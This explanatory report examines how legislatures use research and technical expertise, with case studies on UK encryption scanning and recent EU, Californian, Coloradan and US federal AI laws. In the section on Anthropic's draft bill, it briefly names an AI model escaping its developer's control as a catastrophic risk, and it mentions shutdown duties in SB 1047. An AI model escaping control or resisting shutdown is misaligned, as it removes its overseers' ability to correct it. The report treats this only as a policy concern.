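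The emails seem to have changed what legislators said about research as well as how often they mentioned it. Posts with language about data and analysis rose by 67 percent, while posts about carrying out or sharing new research fell by 69 percent. (The article's abstract gives the fall as 31 percent, but the ratio of 0.31 in its results means a fall of 69 percent.) Scott and colleagues suggest that legislators who kept receiving studies may have felt less need for more. The team did not check whether the posts were accurate, and changes in posts may not lead to changes in legislation.

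### Briefings on real bills

Adam Zelizer's *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018) measured whether legislators supported particular bills. Zelizer worked with a staffer for the Veterans Caucus in the lower house of a southern state, where legislators work part-time and have few aides. The staffer briefed nearly all of the 76 participating members in person. Each member heard about four bills, picked at random from a list of 16, and got a one-page summary of the current law, the problem and the likely cost.

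Members cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills they had heard about and 8.1 percent of the rest. The difference was 5.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval of about 1 to 10 points. That is a relative increase of more than 60 percent, but the absolute effect was small. Zelizer told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that talking to 20 legislators won one cosponsor.

One of the 16 bills contained a drafting error serious enough that powerful lobbyists opposed it, and the staffer's briefing pointed out the flaw. Members who heard that briefing were 17 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill than members who did not. Of all these experiments, this comes closest to testing the job of technical staff, because an employee of the legislature found a defect and members acted on the warning. However, this is only one bill, and Zelizer picked it out after the fact. The sponsor also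 seems to have fixed the error before the floor vote, in which case some members were voting against a flaw that was no longer there. Staff may therefore need to update members when a flaw they warned about has been fixed.

Most of the bills were uncontroversial, and few legislators want to be seen opposing veterans. A one-page summary would probably have much less effect on a legislator's position on abortion or gun control.

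### Does it matter who gives the briefing?

A year later, Zelizer and two colleagues tested in the same chamber whether it mattered who briefed members (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer 2023, *The Limits of Lobbying*). They had a caucus staffer brief some members and an outside advocate brief others, using the same information. The advocate was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who knew many of the members.

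| Who briefed the member | Share of bills cosponsored | Difference from no briefing, after adjusting for which bills were involved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16.3% | |
| Outside advocate | 13.5% | −1.2 points |
| Caucus staffer | 26.7% | +4.0 points |

By chance, the staffer had drawn two of the most popular bills, so the raw shares overstate how persuasive the staffer was. Once Camp and colleagues allowed for this, the staffer's effect shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 3.1, so the true effect could be zero. Their abstract nevertheless describes the staffer's information as influential. It is fairer to say that the estimate is close to the previous year's, when the evidence was stronger, and that the advocate's briefings showed no sign of working.

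They also ran three experiments in a northern state with a full-time legislature, where two lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators research on education funding and asked them to tweet their support. The research made no measurable difference. No more than 3.4 percent of legislators in any group tweeted, so these experiments could have missed a small effect.

This is the best experimental evidence that a legislature benefits from employing its own experts, but it is thin. It fits Weiss's finding that committee staff valued information more when they trusted its source. However, the lobbyists all became involved after the bills were drafted. Camp and colleagues acknowledge that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, when they can supply the text itself, as ALEC does with its model bills.

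### Brazilian mayors

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities that measured whether officials went on to adopt a policy. The experiment first showed that mayors would pay to learn the results of studies and changed their beliefs when they heard them. The mayors valued large studies more than small ones, but made no distinction between evidence from rich and poor countries.

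The team then invited a random group of mayors to a national convention talk about letters that remind people to pay their taxes, and gave those who came a printed summary. Hearing about the research raised the probability that a municipality sent such letters by 10 percentage points. Columbia Business School describes the effect as a 33 percent increase, 15 to 24 months later, among those who attended. The two figures agree if about 30 percent of the towns would have sent the letters anyway.

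A single talk had a larger effect here than most of the American programmes did, even though those programmes were judged on much weaker measures. But the policy was cheap, simple and useful to any mayor who wanted more revenue, and a mayor can send letters without persuading a majority of legislators. Few technology laws have these advantages. A rule about medical devices or data networks leaves some people worse off, and they will have their own experts.

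### Two parties, two sets of studies

In all of these experiments, somebody brought research to officials who had not looked for it. When Democrats and Republicans look for research themselves, they do so to different degrees and in different places. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) traced the scientific papers cited in 49,345 congressional committee reports and hearing documents since 1995, and in 191,118 documents from think tanks with a clear ideology.

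Committee documents were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science under Democratic control as under Republican control. Among think tanks, the gap was more than fivefold. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, its documents cited on average 196 more papers in the following Congress, so the difference does not come only from the parties running different committees. The gap appeared in 20 of 23 scientific fields.

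The parties also rarely cite the same research. Both parties cited 31 percent of the papers that congressional committees cited at least twice. If party made no difference to which papers a committee chose, the figure would be about 59 percent. *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026) examines the papers both parties use. According to Northwestern University, these are more common in economics than on subjects such as race and gender.

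Furnas and colleagues compare two think tank papers on the minimum wage. The left-leaning Urban Institute mostly cited studies of who gains from a higher wage, while the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute cited studies of how many jobs it eliminates. Only one of the 62 studies cited appeared in both papers. Even if each think tank described its studies accurately, a legislator who read only one paper would have missed half of the question.

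Trust may be part of the explanation. In a survey of about 3,500 congressional aides, officials, lobbyists and others who work in politics, 96 percent of Democrats at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64 percent of Republicans. Complete trust was less common, at 44 percent of Democrats and 10 percent of Republicans. Scientists are also mostly Democrats and may choose questions that interest Democratic politicians, which would leave Republicans with less research to cite.

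Hearing documents include witnesses' prepared statements, so some of the citations reflect whom a committee invited rather than what its members read. Citing less science doesn't necessarily mean using less evidence, but in a preliminary check, Furnas and colleagues found no sign that Republicans made up the difference with witnesses from outside the research community.

Zelizer's briefings also widened divisions among legislators, because they mainly influenced those who already tended to support the sponsor's bills. But in a separate experiment, when legislators discussed bills face to face in a caucus, support rose most among members of the party opposite the sponsor's. Legislators may learn differently when their opponents are present, which is one argument for the French practice of having a deputy and a senator from rival parties write a report together.

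### Learning, or looking for ammunition?

Crowley and colleagues tried to separate learning from the search for arguments by asking staff how much they valued research for understanding a problem, for making a decision directly, and for defending or attacking an existing proposal. They call the last use "tactical", which is close to what other researchers call "symbolic" use.

After the programme, treated offices valued research 7 percent more highly than control offices did as a way to understand problems. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they valued it for direct decisions or tactical use. The positive result is not very secure, because its p-value was 0.04 and, with three separate tests, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about one time in nine.

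Penn State's announcement went further, stating that participating members did not become more likely to pick statistics to defend an entrenched position. But the team had asked aides what they valued without observing what members did. Aides who had just spent months with friendly researchers might also have hesitated to say they wanted evidence to defend a fixed position. The trial found no sign that expert help encourages cherry-picking, but it was not well suited to detecting it.

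Behaviour is better evidence of learning than survey answers. The Brazilian mayors who sent out letters and the legislators who turned against a flawed bill probably would not have done so without the information. In both cases the information was new to them and they had no strong reason to resist it. In Britain's argument over encrypted messages, by contrast, lawmakers had heard the technical case many times and wanted something that it rules out.

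### Scanning private messages in Britain

Services such as WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read it. This protects journalists, patients and businesses, but also people who share images of child sexual abuse. The British government's Online Safety Bill proposed to let Ofcom, the communications regulator, order a service to detect such images, including in private messages.

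In July 2023 dozens of British security researchers objected to the Online Safety Bill in an open letter. A company that cannot read its users' messages can search them only by weakening the encryption or by putting a scanner on each user's phone that checks images before the phone encrypts them. The researchers argued that no technology could keep a message confidential from third parties and also let a third party inspect it. A hacker might exploit such a scanner, or a government might use it to search for other material. Signal and WhatsApp said they would leave Britain or accept being blocked there rather than weaken their encryption.

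Scanners also make mistakes, and the arithmetic is the same as in OTA's lie detector example. If a service carries a billion images a day and its scanner wrongly flags one innocent image in 100,000, it will flag about 10,000 innocent images a day, and somebody may have to look at them.

Ministers replied that companies had a duty to protect children in private spaces as well as public ones, and that the power was a last resort. In September 2023, the junior minister Lord Parkinson told the House of Lords that Ofcom could require scanning only if it was technically feasible and the technology met minimum accuracy standards. Many people took this as a retreat. The government said its policy had not changed, and it left the power in the bill, which became law that October.

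Section 121 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom require a service to use "accredited technology" to find child abuse content "whether communicated publicly or privately." For terrorism content, the power covers only public communication. Ofcom can also order a company to use its best endeavours to develop or find suitable technology. The section contains no exception for encrypted services. It requires a notice to be "necessary and proportionate," but it does not include the minister's words about technical feasibility.

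Parliament did add some protections. Before issuing a notice, Ofcom must get a report from a skilled person, warn the company, and consider matters listed in the act. Ofcom's *Consultation* on the power explains that the technology must also be accredited, by Ofcom or someone it appoints, against standards that the government sets on Ofcom's advice.

More than two years later, Ofcom was still preparing to use the power. Its *Annual Report on Notices to deal with terrorism content and/or CSEA content* (2026), which went to Parliament in February, describes Ofcom's work during 2025 as preparatory. On 8 May 2026, Ofcom published guidance on how it would use the power and sent the government its advice on accuracy. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom favoured accreditation through audits and rejected compulsory independent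 testing. The government still had to set the standards before Ofcom could accredit any technology, so Ofcom could not yet use its legal power to make a service scan.

### Ignorance or choice?

A lack of expert advice does not easily explain this outcome. The researchers' letter was public, newspapers had reported the companies' threats, and Parliament had employed its own science advisers for more than 30 years. The wording of the act also suggests that its drafters understood a good deal. They treated private messages differently for terrorism and child abuse, so they had thought about privacy and decided that only child abuse justified the intrusion. They also included a power to make companies develop the technology, which would be unnecessary if it already worked.

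A deliberate choice to keep the power is therefore the better explanation, and there were political reasons for it. Removing the power would have looked like giving up on abused children because technology companies had complained. Keeping it put pressure on the companies to look for a solution and left the hardest decision to Ofcom and a later government.

Not everyone who voted for the act necessarily understood the objection. The minister treated scanning as an engineering problem that someone might eventually solve. The researchers had said that scanning conflicts with the very idea of a confidential message, so waiting would not help. A legislator who heard both could reasonably conclude that the experts were just being cautious about what was possible today. A legislator with absorptive capacity, which here means enough technical background to follow the objection, would have noticed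 that the minister and the researchers were describing different problems.

More expertise might not have changed the vote, but it could have improved the act's text. Parliament could have written the minister's promise about feasibility into section 121, where it would bind his successors. It could also have required scanning tools to meet a minimum standard of security. The standards in the act concern accuracy, meaning how reliably a tool identifies illegal content, and a very accurate scanner could still give hackers a way into every phone that runs it. Ofcom can consider that risk when it decides whether a notice is proportionate, but no accreditation standard requires the tool to be secure.

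## Who supplied the technical knowledge behind recent AI laws?

The British debate over encryption was largely public, so it is fairly clear what Parliament had heard. Most AI bills have a thinner public record, but someone who knows the technology can still compare a bill's requirements with what engineers can do, and can sometimes trace a definition or a number to the people who proposed it.

### An audit of labelling bills

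Bills that require labels on AI-generated content suit this kind of check because researchers have studied the labels closely. The labels can be visible notices, watermarks (patterns hidden in an image, a sound or a choice of words for software to detect) or metadata (information attached to a file, such as who made it and when).

*AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) analysed 43 legislative documents from 2022 to the start of 2025: ten bills in Congress, 32 from 18 US states, and the EU AI Act. Seven became law. Two researchers classified each document by six parameters, which are worded as questions in the table.

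| Question | What the 43 documents do |
|---|---|
| What counts as AI content? | 17 cover any use of AI, 8 only "substantial" use or similar, and 15 apply a further test, such as whether the content would fool a reasonable person; 3 don't define it |
| Which uses does the bill cover? | 20 cover all uses and 23 only particular ones, most often elections; 6 make exceptions |
| Who must do what? | 26 make users label content, 14 make AI providers do it, 7 forbid removing labels, and 10 tell agencies to develop standards |
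| Which kind of label? | 38 leave this broad; 5 name a type |
| What must the label be like? | 26 set general requirements, such as "clear and conspicuous"; 25 set specific ones, such as a font size; 7 set none |
| What is the penalty? | 13 set fines, 8 rely on an existing law, and 22 mention no penalty |

Some questions allow more than one answer per document. The figure of 38 also seems to include four documents that only call for standards and don't require labels.

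Some requirements don't match what the technology can do. The 14 bills aimed at providers describe the providers' duty so broadly that, read literally, it covers every output. But a text watermark is a hidden pattern made by slightly changing which words a model chooses, so it can't be added when only one wording is correct, such as when a user asks for the opening sentence of *Moby-Dick*. The provider could add a notice at the end, but the user could delete it.

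Some bills also require more information than a watermark can hold. Four require details such as the time of creation. Recording the minute a file was made takes about 20 bits, even if the year is already known, while a text watermark can usually carry only a few. Metadata can hold much more, but it is lost when someone takes a screenshot. California's SB 942, which became law in 2024, requires a hidden label that contains the date and time and is extremely hard to remove, as far as is technically feasible. Fábrega and colleagues illustrate the conflict with text, but SB 942 requires labels only on images, video and audio, which can hold more data, so the problem is less severe than their example suggests.

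Seven bills forbid people to remove labels. Ordinary image compression can destroy a watermark, so under some of these bills a person might break the law by compressing a photo. Researchers also need to remove watermarks to test how well they work. Only Ohio's bill limits the ban to people who mean to hide that the content came from AI.

The oddest gap is that only two of the 14 bills that call for hidden labels mention a way to detect them. Under the other 12, a company could in theory comply with a watermark that nobody can detect.

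### What the audit shows about legislatures

Fábrega and colleagues did not measure legislative capacity, so their study can't show whether legislatures with more technical staff write better labelling bills. Both bills that mention detection came from California, which has the best-resourced state legislature but is also home to many AI companies. Two bills are also too few to support a conclusion.

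The broad wording of the 38 bills is not always a mistake, either, because a statute that named one type of watermark would soon be out of date. Fábrega and colleagues were pleased to find that no bill required a specific product. Requirements that nobody could meet if a court read them literally are better evidence of weak technical drafting, but they come mostly from bills that failed, usually because the legislative session ended. Many sponsors introduce bills to draw attention to a problem, and a committee might have corrected the errors before a vote.

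The audit shows that governments already had much of the missing knowledge. Fábrega and colleagues also read six policy documents from agencies, the White House and the European Parliament, most of which discussed the technology in more depth than the bills did. In a 2023 briefing on watermarks, the European Parliament's researchers warned that people could remove or forge them, and asked who should be able to detect them. The EU AI Act, passed the following year, requires providers' labels to be robust only as far as is technically feasible. Whether or not the briefing influenced that wording, it shows that a legislature's own researchers can explain such a problem before a law is final.

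### How training-compute thresholds work

Laws aimed at the most powerful AI models need a way to say which models they cover. Most use a training-compute threshold, so lawmakers have had to pick a number. The usual estimate for a language model is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore uses about:

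6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

Training the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, took more computation than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations but less than California's threshold of 10²⁶. Meta would have had to train a model of that size on roughly 42 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

The measure is popular because a company can calculate it before training starts, while nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. It's also harder to argue about than a phrase such as "highly capable."

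The amount of computing used to train a model measures effort rather than danger. Better data and methods let developers build an equally capable model with fewer operations. A developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which passes on some of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computing. Many recent models give better answers when they work on a question for longer, and that computing doesn't count as training. A small model trained on data about viruses might be more dangerous than a much larger one that writes advertisements.

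Someone who doesn't know how a model is built can miscalculate the computation used to train it. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion at a time, and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Counting all trillion parameters gives 9 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the EU threshold. The correct calculation counts only the 50 billion and gives 4.5 × 10²⁴, which is below it. An aide with some training in machine learning would probably notice the difference, but most lawyers would not.

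A threshold therefore works best as a first filter for picking out models to examine more closely. Lawmakers who rely on it for more than that need a way to change it and advisers who can tell them when it has stopped working.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, contained no compute threshold and almost nothing on general-purpose models. Commission officials drafted it after taking advice from a group of 52 experts from universities, companies and civil society. The proposal regulated AI systems by their intended purpose, such as sorting job applications. This suited most AI products of the time but was a poor fit for a model that can do thousands of different tasks.

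The Council, which represents national governments, noticed the gap first. In late 2021 its Slovenian presidency proposed a text that mentioned general-purpose systems mainly to exempt their developers. The Council reversed this a year later, adopting a position that applied some of the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems that customers could use for high-risk purposes. It did so on 6 December 2022, six days after the release of ChatGPT, so governments had done most of the work before the public took much interest. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, had argued for covering general-purpose systems, while OpenAI had told EU officials that GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk.

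The European Parliament went further in June 2023. It wanted every developer of a "foundation model," roughly the same as a general-purpose model, to assess and reduce risks, check the training data and register the model. Developers of systems that generate content would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had used.

That November France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules on the models themselves and proposed codes of conduct instead. Two promising AI companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had warned that strict rules would hold them back. The negotiators settled on two tiers in December. All general-purpose models would have to meet basic documentation and copyright rules, and those posing a "systemic risk" would also need safety testing, incident reporting and better security. The act presumes that a model is in the higher tier if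 its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

None of the three institutions had included that number in its opening position. It emerged during private negotiations, so it is hard to trace to a particular adviser. The Commission later said the threshold covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, the most advanced models at the time. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a threshold of 10²⁶ would have left it out. The negotiators seem to have decided roughly which models they wanted to cover and then chosen a threshold that included them.

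The two tiers were a political compromise between governments that wanted light rules and a parliament that wanted strict ones. Setting the threshold took technical knowledge, but no calculation could have shown that models become dangerous at 10²⁵. The act partly allows for this by letting the Commission change the threshold, or move a model that falls below it into the higher tier because of the model's abilities or number of users.

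### California's two attempts

The main outside help for California's first bill, SB 1047, came from the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco. This advocacy group was one of three official sponsors when Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. In California, official sponsors are outside groups that promote a bill and often help to write it. The bill's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations matched the one in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Wiener later added a minimum training cost of $100 million.

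AI companies and researchers asked for many changes, some technical and others about how much power the state should have. The bill required developers to be able to shut a model down, which is impossible once other people have downloaded copies, so Wiener limited this duty to copies the developer controls. After criticism from Anthropic and others, he also dropped a proposed new regulator and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred.

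Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a law covering only the largest models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He then sought advice from a group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. All three were well qualified, but Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, so the group did not start from a neutral position.

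Its report, finished in June 2025, favoured whistleblower protections, incident reporting, outside checks of companies' claims and requirements that companies disclose more about their safety practices. It found compute a useful measure but advised lawmakers to combine it with others. Wiener revised his new bill, SB 53, to follow much of this advice, and Newsom signed it that September.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
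|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Second test | Training cost above $100 million | Annual revenue above $500 million, for the strictest duties |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Reporting of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |

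The main change was to require companies to explain what they do about harm instead of holding them responsible for preventing it. The expert report helped justify that change, but how much to demand of companies was a political choice. The revenue test was also largely political, since it spares small companies without making powerful models safer.

Newsom's technical objection did not determine the content of SB 53 either. The law has the same compute threshold as the bill he vetoed and also leaves out small, specialised models. Wiener's earlier version of SB 53 included outside audits from 2030, in line with the experts' advice, but lawmakers removed them before the final vote.

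Companies supplied some of SB 53's content without drafting it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published safety frameworks of the kind it requires. When lawmakers turn existing practice into law, they know that companies can comply, but they also let the companies' own habits set the standard.

### Colorado's borrowed definitions

Colorado's 2024 AI Act aimed to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. People involved in the act have described its drafting in detail, and they mention many kinds of advisers but no technical staff employed by the legislature.

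Colorado's AI act began with a group of lawmakers from nearly 30 states, who started meeting in the summer of 2023 under James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank whose members include many technology companies, organised the meetings. According to the law blog Byte Back (2024), the lawmakers met seven times and heard from experts in several fields. Robert Rodriguez, the Colorado senator who sponsored the act, says on a law firm's podcast that people from think tanks, education and industry taught the lawmakers "all the basics of AI" (Regulatory Oversight, *AI, Algorithms, and Accountability*, 2026). For legislators with few staff, the meetings were an inexpensive way to become better able to understand and use outside expertise.

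Rodriguez and Maroney coordinated their drafts, and Rodriguez took some definitions from the EU AI Act. His Colorado bill, filed on 10 April 2024, largely copied Maroney's Connecticut bill. Less professional legislatures often copy bills from other states. The Connecticut bill failed after the governor threatened a veto, but Colorado's passed on 8 May, only four weeks after it was filed.

Lawmakers dropped some ideas for practical reasons. David Stauss, a privacy lawyer on the same podcast, recalls a suggestion that companies file every risk assessment with the attorney general. The drafters rejected it because the state might not have had the server space to store the files or the staff to read them. Other cuts were closer to concessions. For example, lawmakers removed rules for general-purpose models from Rodriguez's first version to narrow the bill and answer objections.

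Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI act in May 2024 but expressed doubts about it, and the legislature set up the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force to suggest improvements. Only four of its 26 members were legislators. Its *Report and Recommendations* (2025) lists a law professor's talk on legal and technical definitions of AI, 14 presentations by companies and business groups, and about five presentations on its public interest panels. The task force agreed on a few minor fixes, but not on who should have to prevent discrimination or how much a system must affect a decision before the law applies.

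### Two years of delay and revision

In April 2025 Rodriguez proposed a narrower law that would also have taken effect later. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, thought industry had won nearly everything it asked for but still considered what was left of the law strong. The bill failed as the session ended.

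Polis called a special session that August, partly to deal with the state's budget. The session drew four rival AI bills and more than 150 lobbyists, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act*. Negotiators nearly agreed on how to divide liability between developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, the businesses that use them, but the deal collapsed. Representative Brianna Titone, one of the original sponsors, told her colleagues that large technology companies "do not want any liability," The Colorado Sun (2025) reported. A software industry group said the deal "fell short" and called for clearer, more practical rules. Lawmakers agreed only to move the law's start date from February to June 2026 (Akin Gump, *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205*, 2025).

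Polis then appointed a working group of 18 people, including representatives of industry, consumers and labour. *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that the Colorado Chamber of Commerce had recommended appointing the group and that the group's meetings were not fully open to the public. In March 2026 Polis announced that the group had agreed unanimously on a new framework. However, nearly every member had also voted for "targeted revisions" to it, according to a news report republished by ArcaMax.

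Colorado also faced pressure from outside the state. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April to overturn the 2024 act, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case. The state's attorney general agreed not to enforce the act for the time being.

Rodriguez introduced a replacement, SB 189, on 1 May 2026. It closely resembled the working group's draft. The Senate passed it by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May. Its duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The 2024 act therefore never took effect in its original form. The dispute now concerns the attorney general's proposed rules, which business groups want him to revise, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

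### Which changes were technical?

Rice's *SB 189* (2026), written for the Future of Privacy Forum, compares the 2024 act with the replacement bill. Readers can use the comparison to separate corrections to the text from changes that decide whose interests prevail.

| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 bill | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting personal data | A right to correct wrong data | The same right, plus wording for companies that the state's privacy law exempts | Technical: closes a legal gap |
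| Which systems count | AI that can alter the outcome of an important decision | Technology that processes personal data and has more than a trivial influence on the decision | Both |
| Human review of an unfavourable decision | If "technically feasible" | If "commercially reasonable" | Political |
| Preventing discrimination | A duty of reasonable care, with yearly impact assessments for deployers | No such duty | Political |
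| Legal fault | Not covered | Divided between developers and deployers under existing discrimination law | Mostly political |

The new definition of covered systems is partly technical because it gives software companies clearer criteria to check for. It also affects how many businesses the law applies to, which is why the two sides argued about it for two years. An engineer could tell lawmakers whether a hiring tool's score can change a hiring decision, but not how much influence should trigger a legal duty.

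The change to human review is the clearest example of a political choice that looks technical. Whether a company can let a person reconsider a decision is a factual question, and the answer is nearly always yes. A "commercially reasonable" standard gives companies more room to refuse because it depends on how much the review costs.

More in-house expertise might have produced clearer definitions in 2024 and perhaps fewer delays. It probably would not have saved the duty to prevent discrimination, because companies understood that duty well and opposed it for that reason.

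The Future of Privacy Forum took part at almost every stage. It organised the group of state lawmakers in 2023, and Rice sat on the 2024 task force and briefed it. The forum then explained the replacement to its members and advised the attorney general on his rules. Outside experts often work on a subject longer than legislators' aides do. The forum's work appears careful, but a legislature that relies on one organisation for so long may struggle to notice that organisation's blind spots.

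### Congress in 2026

Congress prepared more for legislating on AI than it does for most technologies. In 2024 a House task force of 24 members consulted more than 100 experts from companies, universities, government and civil society. In April 2026 its former leaders, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, introduced a package of over 20 proposals based partly on the task force's report, according to *REPS LIEU AND OBERNOLTE INTRODUCE BIPARTISAN BILL TO ADVANCE AMERICAN LEADERSHIP* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). The package mostly supports research, education and voluntary standards, which are easier to agree on than binding rules.

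The next proposals were for binding rules. On 4 June Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they and two more members from each party introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers independent evaluation and reporting for the most advanced models, according to Obernolte's office.

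Obernolte, one of the main authors, has a degree in artificial intelligence, so he could judge technical advice for himself, much as Christian Bataille could on French nuclear waste. But very few other members could take his place.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December, describes three more major proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so the sponsors of the revised FRONTIER Act appear to have changed their position considerably since the June draft. As of early December, none had passed.

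### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published another proposal, a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the main provisions. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and test companies and their most advanced models. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

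The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The government would also have to prove this in court, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

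California's SB 53 also uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but to define the catastrophic risks that companies must plan for and report on. In Anthropic's draft, they set the minimum danger that would justify government action. A drafter can therefore copy a definition accurately and still change what a law does, and neither a plagiarism score nor an engineer checking the numbers would reveal the change.

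The draft would also have overridden some state laws. After critics objected, Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite the clause. The mistake mattered because a few words in such a clause can decide whether laws in California or New York remain in force.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. He also feared that passing a weak law would prevent a stronger one. Anthropic replied that the bill reflected proposals it had made openly since June, which it called "sensible policies."

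According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said in December that some congressional offices had asked for legislative language, that his team had gone further than he intended, and that he had not read the draft. If his account is right, the draft came about partly because some offices wanted text and turned to a company they might soon be regulating.

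### Should companies write the first draft?

The best argument for accepting such drafts is that AI companies' staff know things nobody else does, such as how long a safety test takes, what a model's developers can see during training, and which security measures slow an attacker down. Congress can't easily hire these people, so a company's draft can prevent mistakes like those in the labelling bills. A written draft is also easier to criticise than a lobbyist's private advice to an aide. Hashim could compare Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act clause by clause.

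That benefit depends on the text being public, though, and in this case it became public only through a leak. Like companies, federal agencies help draft bills in confidence, but an agency doesn't profit directly when a law is weak.

The argument from expertise also applies to less of a bill than it seems to. Anthropic's engineers may know better than any congressional aide how to test whether a model can help to make a weapon, but they have no special knowledge of how many deaths should justify blocking a product, who should pay the evaluators, or whether Colorado should be able to pass its own law. The disputes over the draft were mostly about questions like these. A company's expertise in testing can lead people to give its answers to these questions more weight than they deserve.

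A company's involvement does not guarantee good drafting either, as the clause on state laws showed. People who understand AI models may know little about how courts interpret statutes.

The same caution applies to other outside groups. An advocacy organisation helped to write SB 1047, and a think tank with corporate members organised the discussions behind Colorado's act. Neither stood to gain as directly as a company that sells AI, but both had views about what the law should do. Banning outside drafts would remove much of the technical knowledge that legislatures now get, and would probably push it into private meetings.

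Requiring sponsors to disclose which organisations supplied a bill's text would be more practical, because other members would then know which clauses to check. Congressional offices could also ask companies for narrower help, such as a definition of "training compute" or data on how long an evaluation takes, and leave the powers and penalties to their own drafters. An office would still need someone able to judge the answer, as with Dell's model text on electronic waste.

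## What follows for the bodies that write and enforce AI rules?

After an AI law passes, somebody has to decide what its terms mean in practice, check whether companies comply, and notice when its numbers are out of date. Legislatures mostly leave this work to agencies, and research on legislatures is only a partial guide to how well agencies will do it.

An agency works on one subject for years, while a congressional aide covers many and often needs an answer before a vote. OTA's two-year studies came too late for some committees but might suit an agency that revises a rule every few years. OTA also had to rely on its powerful board members to get data from reluctant departments, whereas some AI regulators can fine a company that refuses to answer. And an agency usually has to give reasons that a court can examine, so it can't ignore its own experts as easily as a legislator can.

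An agency can do only what its statute allows, and others control its budget. GAO's scientists nearly lost much of their funding in a dispute unrelated to science, and the same could happen to an AI regulator.

### Who can make rules, and who can only test?

Four bodies, one of them with a separate panel of advisers, show how much legal powers vary.

| Body | Power over companies | Size | Access to models |
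|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, part of the European Commission | Enforces binding rules and can impose fines | 145 staff, including 38 in its AI safety team | Can demand it |
| The EU's Scientific Panel | None; advises the office and can send it formal warnings | 60 outside experts | Through the office |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | None; tests models and works on voluntary standards | Budget of about $11 million | By agreement |
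| UK AI Security Institute | None; tests models and advises the government | More than 100 technical staff | By agreement |
| New York's RAISE Act office | Can write and enforce binding rules | New; the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Companies must report safety incidents to its department |

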